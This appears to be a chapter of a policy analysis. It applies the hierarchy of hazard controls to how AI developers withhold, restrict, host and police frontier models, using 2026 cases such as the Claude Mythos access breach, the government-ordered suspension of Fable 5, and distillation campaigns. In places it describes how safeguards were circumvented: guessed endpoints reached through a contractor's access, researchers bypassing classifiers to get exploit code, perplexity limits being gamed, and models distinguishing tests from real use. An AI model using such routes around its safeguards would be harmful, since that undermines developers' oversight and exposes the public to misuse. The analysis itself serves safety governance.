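The formula also shows why even a well-meaning company may not withhold a model. If dk is 0.9, withholding it spares the world only a tenth of u, while the company loses all the revenue. Managers may reasonably ask whether the same money would reduce more risk if spent elsewhere.

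### The evidence for d and k

There is very little evidence about the value of d. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but this does not give a figure for d. The pause also stopped only training and testing and left the public service running, so customers had no immediate reason to leave.

The value of d depends on which rivals have a similar model. If no one else has the dangerous capability, d starts near zero because users can't switch to another model that has it. It rises as rivals catch up. An analyst should therefore estimate d for each period the decision covers, such as the first six months and the year after that, instead of choosing one number.

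The estimate also has to focus on the users who pose the risk. Most people use a model for harmless work, and if the developer withheld its new model, many would probably stay with the older one. But someone planning an attack will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If misuse accounts for most of u, d should be the share of would-be attackers who switch to another developer, and k should be the risk from the models they choose. Both could be much higher than figures based on ordinary customers.

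*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the likelihood of misuse or loss of control depends heavily on how carefully developers build and test their models. This is a reason to expect k to vary between developers, and it explains why k might not be 1, but it doesn't show which developers are safer. Companies' published safety frameworks are only modest evidence of that, because a promise to screen requests doesn't show how many dangerous ones get through.

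Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge how rivals compare. Like every other developer, it also has an obvious reason to think well of its own safeguards, so an outside estimate of k would be worth much more than a company's own.

Anthropic's policy does require it to show some of its reasoning. The requirement applies if the company judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because other developers' models would pose risks anyway. It must then publish:

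- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report, which is the natural place for estimates of d and k. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is high enough to trigger the requirement, and Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

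The policy also commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in some circumstances that fit the formula. One is a clear lead over every competitor, which makes d low. Another is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, which makes k low, though Anthropic then has to delay only until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. But both commitments require clear evidence about competitors, which is often missing.

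### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is how one company's decision affects the pace of the whole field. It treats rivals' models as fixed, but a release may push other companies to start their next training runs sooner, in which case u understates the harm of releasing. The formula also understates the benefit of holding back if a pause persuades even one other developer to stop.

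The effect can also go the other way. Customers who move to a rival bring money that it can spend on a larger model, which would give it more valuable weights to guard and a more capable system in internal use. The formula has no term for this, because w covers only theft from the first developer and that developer's internal use. A company that expects its rivals to grow this way should add the extra harm to dku.

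Another gap in the formula is that it assigns no harm to users who don't move, although many will keep using an older model that has its own risks. An analyst can correct for this by measuring u as the extra harm from the new model compared with the old one.

Finally, the formula counts harms but not benefits, apart from the safety research in s. For example, a model that finds flaws in encryption may help defenders repair them. A positive saving therefore shows that holding back would reduce harm, but not that the developer should hold back.

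### Shared limits on capability

If every capable developer accepts the same limit, users can't switch to a developer outside it, so d falls to zero and withholding a model avoids all of u. If only some developers accept the limit, d falls partway, by an amount that depends on how good the other developers' models are.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits would cap how far it can exceed human ability and could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that the rules must be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, which is essentially the displacement problem.

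Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. That seems a fair description of the current version. A moving limit can still restrict a developer, but only if someone else decides when it moves.

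#### Measuring progress by perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limiting training by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores mean better prediction. Developers would agree not to train models to score below a certain perplexity until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

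Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to start the process, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in response on 4 December, gives Anthropic's figures and offers to collaborate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Lorica (2026) reports two of them in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

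Some evidence supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns later. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same perplexity after the first stage, but o3 later scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which is also the stage when OpenAI's agent reached the internet in September.

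Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the gap using models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true at the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly under such a limit. Developers with no other way to improve their models might put far more effort into reinforcement learning, and the limit would then achieve less.

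Companies could also game the measure. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that sometimes occurs. The model would satisfy any limit and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this easily, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from legitimate design choices, so auditors would need to examine the training methods and data.

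Like Kaplan, Larsen and colleagues worry about what happens while the perplexity limit is in force. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once the limit loosened or someone broke it. A thief or a departing employee could also take the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement, which would make displacement worse. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research into better methods too. They still support the perplexity limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

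Karpf asked in September whether the AI industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit can improve safety and also protect the leading company's position, which is another reason to have someone outside the industry set it.

#### The planned Manchester Compact

Governments can reach developers that would never join a voluntary agreement. On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, it could apply to more rival developers than a deal among American companies.

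The compact's four planned subjects would probably reduce k more than d. Independent checks could expose weak safeguards and give everyone better evidence about which developers are riskier. But none of the four would itself limit training or release, so users could still move to whichever company had the most capable model. The compact is only an aim so far, so an analyst estimating displacement today should not lower d or k because of it.

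## Placing release restrictions in the hierarchy

Release restrictions range from locking a model away and never running it to publishing its files online under a licence. The displacement formula does not capture this range because it treats withholding a model as one decision that works perfectly. These restrictions belong at different levels of the hierarchy, so a company's statement that it has "restricted" a model means little until the company explains how.

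No release restriction counts as elimination, because the weights already exist. A restriction can be an engineering control, like the enclosure around the printing station, or an administrative one, like a list of the employees who may enter the room. Which of the two it is again depends on the hazard. In the comparisons below, a hypothetical model can find and exploit flaws in software, and the hazard is that people outside the company will use it to attack others.

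### The case for calling access limits administrative

NIOSH counts limiting access to hazardous areas as an administrative control, and its reasoning applies fairly well to AI. If a factory lets only six trained people into the printing room, the solvent is still there, and the protection depends on someone enforcing the limit. Similarly, restricting a model to approved customers leaves its capabilities unchanged. Someone has to decide whom to approve, verify applicants' identities, and notice when an approved person changes jobs.

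Keeping a model private also depends on people, though less obviously. Managers have to keep refusing to release it, perhaps while a competitor sells something similar and investors question the decision. The wall around a storage tank works without anyone having to resist that kind of pressure.

NIOSH's one-page chart also supports this view, since it labels only physical changes to the workplace as engineering controls. The weights are already on the developer's servers when training ends, so leaving them there involves no physical change.

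### The case for calling hosted weights an engineering control

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users receive only the model's answers. This isolates the source of the hazard, just as the enclosure isolates the solvent. It also meets several of NIOSH's criteria for a good engineering control, because the barrier is at the source, needs no action from users and is hard for them to interfere with. Someone who has only a login can't copy the weights or privately retrain the model to remove its safeguards, even if they're willing to break the company's rules.

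The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. An engineering control shouldn't rely on people's cooperation, but that could mean the cooperation of outsiders or of the developer's own staff. Hosting works against outsiders whether or not they cooperate, but it relies on staff to maintain the servers. The factory's extractor fan also needs maintenance, and that doesn't make it an administrative control.

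"Engineering control" is therefore a fair label for hosting, provided the developer claims only that hosting stops people from possessing the model. Anyone with an account on a public service, including a criminal, can still use the model by sending it requests.

A useful test is to ask which parts of a restriction would keep working if everyone responsible for it were away for a month. Those parts are engineering controls, and any that would gradually fail are administrative. The weights would stay on the server, and an outsider without an account would still not have one. But a former contractor's login might still work, a customer might share a password, and nobody would read the security alerts.

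### What each restriction relies on

Under the strictest form of *no release*, nobody uses the model. The developer could encrypt the files and keep them on a machine with no network connection, so an attacker would have no service to break into and no user to impersonate. The restriction still depends on whoever holds the keys, and on managers not changing their minds. This arrangement is probably uncommon, since a company that has paid for a training run will usually want to use the model.

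When companies call a model "unreleased", they more often mean *internal use only*. Outsiders have to get past the company's network security and staff logins. Employees need the model for their work, so the main things stopping them from misusing it are rules, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs. Restricting a model to internal use also doesn't isolate it from the outside world, as the incidents during testing in 2026 showed, so isolating it requires separate network barriers.

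When a developer admits only approved customers, software reliably checks each login and rejects everyone else. But a valid login doesn't show whether the developer should have approved that customer, and often doesn't show who is using it.

In a *staged release*, a developer starts with a smaller model or a small group of users and expands later. A strong technical barrier may protect the next stage, but the benefit of staging depends on people looking for problems and being willing to stop if they find any.

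*Limits by country* are easy to automate but unreliable, because software can block internet addresses from a particular country, but a user can disguise an address with a cheap, widely available service. Limits by nationality are even harder to enforce, because an internet address doesn't show its user's nationality. Someone has to check documents, and users have to supply genuine ones.

Most of these restrictions include *hosted access*, which can also be the only restriction, as when a developer opens its service to the public. The developer doesn't have to own the servers. Anthropic offered its most restricted model of April 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, so an analyst should ask who guards the weights on each service.

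Once a model's weights are published, the only physical obstacle to running it is the need for hardware, which people can rent. A licence may forbid attacks, but it does not physically prevent them.

The table classifies each restriction as a control on misuse by outsiders.

| Restriction | Closest level | Can the developer still cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Engineering for the storage, administrative for the decision | Outsiders have none to lose |
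| Internal use only | Engineering against outsiders, mostly administrative against staff | Yes |
| Approved customers only | Administrative, with an engineering control at the login | Yes, one account at a time or all at once |
| Staged release | Administrative, plus whatever protects the next stage | Only for stages that it hosts |
| Limits by country | Mostly administrative | Yes, if it hosts the model |
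| Hosted access for the public | Engineering against copying the weights, but not against using the model | Yes |
| Published weights | Administrative, if there is a licence | No |

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model that was powerful for its time. The company announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, but withheld it because of concerns about malicious uses. It instead published a smaller version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), compared with about 1.5 billion in the full model.

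By August, OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this plan. In its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the intervals between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full weights on 5 November, just under nine months after the original announcement.

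The full model's weights were behind a real barrier for those nine months, but other researchers got around it without stealing them. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how a team at Brown University trained its own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The team published its weights before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan and colleagues pointed out that delaying a release works as a security strategy only if the model is difficult to replicate. Hosting a model protects its own weights but can't control access to a similar model that someone else trains.

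OpenAI also published the weights at each stage, so it could not take back a version it had released. If someone had discovered a serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version in September, OpenAI could still have kept the full model private, but copies of the smaller one would have remained on thousands of computers.

The plan was to publish unless something went wrong, so OpenAI and its partners had to find any problem in time. OpenAI kept to the plan even though other groups had released larger language models since August, because it wanted to give other developers a complete test case. Openness can also have safety benefits, and OpenAI expected that publishing the weights would help people detect text written by GPT-2.

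### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic did not plan to release this model to the public, and made any wider release of similar models depend on better safeguards.

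Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) describes the method as guessing a web address from the company's naming conventions. The group used the model to build simple websites.

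Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome, so outsiders can't easily judge how complete that finding was.

In this incident, the administrative part of the restriction failed because a contractor with legitimate access to some systems helped people who had none. The engineering part seems to have held, since no report suggests that the group obtained the weights. Without them, the group could use the model only while the servers responded to its requests.

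But a developer that hosts its model can cut off intruders only if somebody notices them. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams called it "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent detection if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic implied. He also suspected that Anthropic was restricting the model mainly because it lacked computing capacity, but his criticism of the monitoring doesn't depend on that guess.

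An approval list can also leave out people who should be on it. Tech Brew noted that CISA, the US government agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, did not have access, although the forum users did. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that such lists let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

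#### How long the limit lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which was sensible given the events of April. By June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws took longer than finding them, so defenders could only partly use the time the restriction gave them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

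On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic made a model of this class available to the public. It released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for selected Glasswing partners. The approval list now determined only who could use the model without the full safeguards.

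The restricted tier has lasted much longer. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into one of three access tiers in a wider programme that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as still available only to vetted organisations.

### Why the weaker part often sets the strength

In the reactor example, both safeguards had to fail, so the analyst multiplied their failure rates. With access restrictions, however, an intruder often needs only one way in, so each additional way adds to the risk.

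Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone breaks into the servers, and a 1 in 10 chance that an approved user lets an outsider in. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.10009

The total chance of a leak, 10.009%, is almost exactly the 1 in 10 contributed by the users. If the developer makes the servers ten times harder to break into, the total falls only to 10.001%. If it instead halves the chance of a leak through users, the total falls to about 5%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a company can truthfully say its server security is excellent and still have a weak restriction.

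The number of users matters as well. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the Mythos leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting someone else in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then:

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
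|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

So a large programme can leak even if its users are very trustworthy. This is awkward for Anthropic, which expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools for cyberdefence. An approval list of that size would still keep out many casual criminals, but an analyst should assume some determined ones will get in.

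The weaker part doesn't always determine the overall risk. If an intruder needs both a customer's password and a computer inside that customer's offices, both barriers have to fail, and the analyst can again multiply the probabilities. A leaked login gives someone temporary use of the model, while stolen weights give them a permanent copy, so the developer may be right to spend heavily on its servers even when a leaked login is far more likely. It should estimate the two risks separately instead of calling the whole arrangement "secure".

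### What a developer can take back

A developer can end hosted access to a model within hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm. That same day, the company announced that it was disabling both models for every customer, although it had already deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

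The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. The shutdown replaced an unenforceable rule with a technical control that needed no enforcement, but it also excluded everyone the order allowed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality.

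Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which the commerce secretary called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable those services.

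People disagree about whether the suspension was justified. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same, and objected to recalling a widely used product over such a narrow finding. Either way, the episode showed that a developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model and later restore it. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but could not have recovered copies already downloaded.

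Withdrawing a model prevents new requests but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. An attacker who obtained working attack code on 10 June still had it on 13 June, and someone who had saved enough of the model's answers could use them to train another model. A developer should therefore count on reversibility only from the moment it can detect a problem, decide what to do and switch the model off.

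There is a strong argument for hosting a model before considering whether to publish its weights, because publication can't be undone. Hosting first is particularly valuable when tests may have missed something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. If a danger emerges a month after release, the developer can shut down a hosted model, but people can keep using copies of published weights.

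Reversibility has drawbacks, however. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, through no fault of their own. People who hold a model's weights don't face that risk, and they can study or adapt the model without the developer's permission. Publishing the weights provides these benefits because the developer gives up control, so a developer can't offer them in full and still be able to withdraw the model.

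The ability to change a restriction also makes it less dependable, because the managers who can switch a model off can open it to everyone. As with a promise not to train, an analyst should check how long the developer has committed to keep the restriction and what has to happen before it ends.

### Other limited releases in 2026

OpenAI introduced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. By June, only vetted security researchers and OpenAI's government and corporate partners had unrestricted access to its models with the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

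GPT-5.6 differed in that the government wanted the restriction more than the developer did. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default. It released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*.

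Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during those 13 days, a Commerce Department centre ran further tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. The approval list did not by itself make the public version safer. Its benefit depended on what the testers found and whether OpenAI acted on it, just as the benefit of a pause in training depends on what the developer does with the time.

The table compares the main cases. Among those from 2026, the breach of the Mythos Preview limit appears to be the only one publicly reported, although undetected breaches would not appear in the public record.

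| Model | Who had access | Main condition | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (2019) | OpenAI and its research partners | OpenAI would watch for misuse of smaller versions | 14 February to 5 November |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Just over 50 organisations, then about 200 | Defensive security work | From 7 April, with a safeguarded successor public on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5, while suspended | No customers | The government had to lift its order | 12 June to 1 July |
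| Claude Mythos 5, after suspension | A set of US organisations at first | Government approval | From 26 June, with later expansion to other vetted users |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies at first | Government approval | 26 June to 9 July |

#### Restricting what users receive

In August, Anthropic tried a restriction that depends less on choosing trustworthy users. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security product in which the model works in the background. The customer selects software for the model to scan and receives a list of vulnerabilities with suggested repairs, but has no text box in which to ask the model for an attack.

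Offering a model only through a product that limits its output is closer to an engineering control than an approval list is, because the limit is part of the product's design. In the printing example, it resembles a machine that delivers finished housings through a slot while the solvent stays inside. An intruder with a leaked login would get only the product's normal output, which is much less than an open conversation with the model would provide.

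Some of the hazard remains, because a description of a vulnerability can help an attacker as well as a defender. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, so the product's safety depends partly on whether it can verify ownership.

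## Placing usage policies and technical safeguards in the hierarchy

A developer that opens a model to everyone no longer chooses who uses it, so it has to influence what users do. It can write rules in a usage policy and build technical safeguards that apply whether or not users have read the rules. Developers usually introduce the two together, which can make the policy look more effective than it is.

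In the comparisons below, the hazard is a public model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the event is a user getting that help through the developer's own service. Stolen weights are excluded because a thief who runs a copy elsewhere hasn't agreed to the usage policy and doesn't pass through any filters on the developer's servers.

### The rules and what enforces them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends input to the company's products, including people who use Claude through another business's software. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

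Most of the document lists prohibitions. Users may not design or produce biological weapons, or alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment. They may not look for flaws in a computer system without its owner's permission. Other rules protect the service. Users may not train AI models on Claude's output without permission, open several accounts to avoid detection, or return under a new account after a ban.

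Anthropic says its Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Real-time safeguards also block some outputs, but Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. For example, a security researcher testing their own company's servers complies with the policy but may still be blocked by a filter and have to apply for an exemption.

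Anthropic's filters would still block the same requests if the company deleted the text of its usage policy. But if it kept the text and switched off the filters, monitoring and bans, someone trying to make a weapon would face only a written prohibition.

A few of the rules require customers to install engineering controls. When a customer lets Claude operate machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the machinery at any time. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must also enforce limits on things like speed, force and temperature. These limits are engineering controls once the customer installs them, but the rule requiring them is an administrative control and protects nobody if the customer ignores it.

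### Why the text is an administrative control

The text of a usage policy is an administrative control because it works only if people follow or enforce it. Against deliberate misuse, it is weaker than most workplace rules. Workers in the printing factory have a good reason to follow the rota, since they would otherwise breathe the solvent themselves. A usage policy protects other people, and it needs the cooperation of the person who intends to harm them.

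A high rate of compliance can therefore be misleading. In the earlier example, ten of 100 million users would seriously try to make a biological weapon. If 99.9% of users obey the policy, 100,000 do not, and the ten are almost certainly among them. The developer could truthfully report excellent compliance without having reduced the risk it worries about most.

The text of a usage policy works better against carelessness than against deliberate misuse. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice from its models before a patient relies on it, and that person must have the authority to change it. A clinic that had never considered such a review may well set one up after reading the rule, because it also wants to avoid harming its patients.

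For catastrophic risks, Anthropic backs its usage policy with technical safeguards. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of policy violations, or both, with a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get round these measures. The company also commits to classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as its first generation.

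### What the text contributes

A written rule gives the developer grounds to act. When the developer closes an account, it can tell the customer which rule they broke, and the customer can dispute it. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of the year, of which 42,000, or about one in nine, succeeded. The right to appeal therefore matters to many honest users.

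Usage policies can also serve as contract terms. A business that builds a product on a model usually has lawyers, a reputation to protect and a lot to lose if the developer withdraws access, so it has good reason to make its own users follow the rules. Contracts can also loosen the rules. For example, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

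Legal action is less dependable. The Next Web described the legal status of copying a model through its answers as unsettled, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover such copying. A developer may also struggle to sue someone who is abroad or unidentified.

Engineers also build safeguards from the rules in a usage policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body for frontier developers, describes how a developer can train a classifier from explicit rules about permitted and forbidden content. Someone has to decide where vaccine research ends and weapons work begins before a classifier can be trained to distinguish them. The policy therefore contributes to an engineering control, but it is the classifier that blocks requests.

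### Evidence from distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically distilling someone else's model without permission. Developers' terms forbid this, but several companies appear to have done it on a very large scale, so it is a good test of how well a usage rule works against people determined to break it.

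In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory about the copying of American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaching American developers' terms of use since at least late 2024, through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

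The developers had already published their own figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three of the six companies. These three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, even though Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

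Anthropic announced better detection and stricter account checks at the same time. Two months later a larger campaign began. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. That is about 640,000 a day and more than 1,000 per account.

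OpenAI had a similar experience in July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July and had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July. It then banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese labs hoping to extract the model's capabilities were a growing part of its customer base.

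| Campaign | Accounts or users | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax against Claude, disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 accounts | Over 16 million exchanges |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba against Claude, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 accounts | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 1 to 28 July 2026 | 15,000 suspicious users by the end | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July alone |

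A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for linking the core of the July activity to Moonshot AI, and OpenAI was unsure whether all of it was related. The American companies are also hardly neutral, since they are accusing their competitors.

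The rules did not stop somebody from opening tens of thousands of prohibited accounts and using them heavily, which matters more for judging a usage policy than who was behind the accounts. The US agencies recommend three immediate actions, none of which involves rewriting the terms of use: developers should detect suspicious behaviour, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another.

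The evidence cannot show what share of would-be copiers the rule deterred, because these figures exclude companies that read the terms and decided against distillation. They also exclude campaigns that nobody detected.

### What this shows about catastrophic misuse

Distillation is strong evidence that a prohibition and repeated account bans will not keep out a well-funded group, so an analyst should assume that a state weapons programme could also get accounts. Distillation is much weaker evidence about whether such a programme could then get what it wanted from the model.

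One reason is that the requests look different. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt is a request for careful data analysis, which thousands of honest customers also want, and only its repetition across many accounts shows that it is distillation. A request for help making a pathogen more lethal is alarming even if it is sent only once, so software that screens individual requests has a better chance of catching it. The capabilities that the US agencies describe are mostly general ones such as coding, reasoning and writing, and do not include weapons.

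The difference in volume, however, makes copying easier to guard against than an attack. Someone copying a model needs a huge number of answers, so the developer has many chances to notice, and blocking most of the answers may be enough to defeat the attempt. Someone planning an attack might need only a few good answers, so monitoring that looks for heavy use could miss them. A safeguard that misses one request in 100 might therefore be excellent against copying but poor against a catastrophe.

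Distillation can also contribute indirectly to catastrophic misuse, because the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's test of whether dangerous skills carry over. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work, one with the stronger model's full reasoning and the other with only the summaries that users normally get. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the first copy scored 36.0% on a test of exploiting known software flaws and the second scored 26.2%.

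The copy trained on summaries did better when both copies had much less room to reason, but the result still suggests that ordinary-looking work can transfer some attacking skill. In the displacement formula, a successful copy with weak safeguards would raise d, because users have another model to move to, and k, because that model is riskier. Both a rule against distillation and people's violations of it therefore matter for safety as well as profits.

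### Classifying the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum divides mitigations into technical ones, which change the model or its infrastructure, and administrative ones, such as policies and decision-making processes. But "technical" is broader than "engineering control". A monitoring system is technical, for example, but may achieve nothing until a member of staff reads its alert. Asking whether a control would still work if staff were absent for a month, as in the discussion of release restrictions, better separates engineering controls from administrative ones.

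| Safeguard | What happens if the staff are away for a month | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the usage policy | Honest users still follow it | Administrative |
| Trained refusals | The model keeps refusing | Engineering, at the weaker end |
| Classifiers that block requests or answers | They keep blocking, but nobody updates them | Engineering |
| Identity checks | Software still checks documents, but nobody decides doubtful cases | Mixed |
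| Monitoring | Alerts pile up unless software can act on them | Mostly administrative |
| Bans | Existing bans hold, but staff make no new ones | Engineering at the login, mostly administrative in the decision |

#### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard is closer to an engineering control than an administrative one, because a refusal does not depend on the cooperation of users or staff. NIOSH classes training as an administrative control, and a trained model behaves somewhat like an employee who has learned the rules, but NIOSH means training for people, who may stop cooperating.

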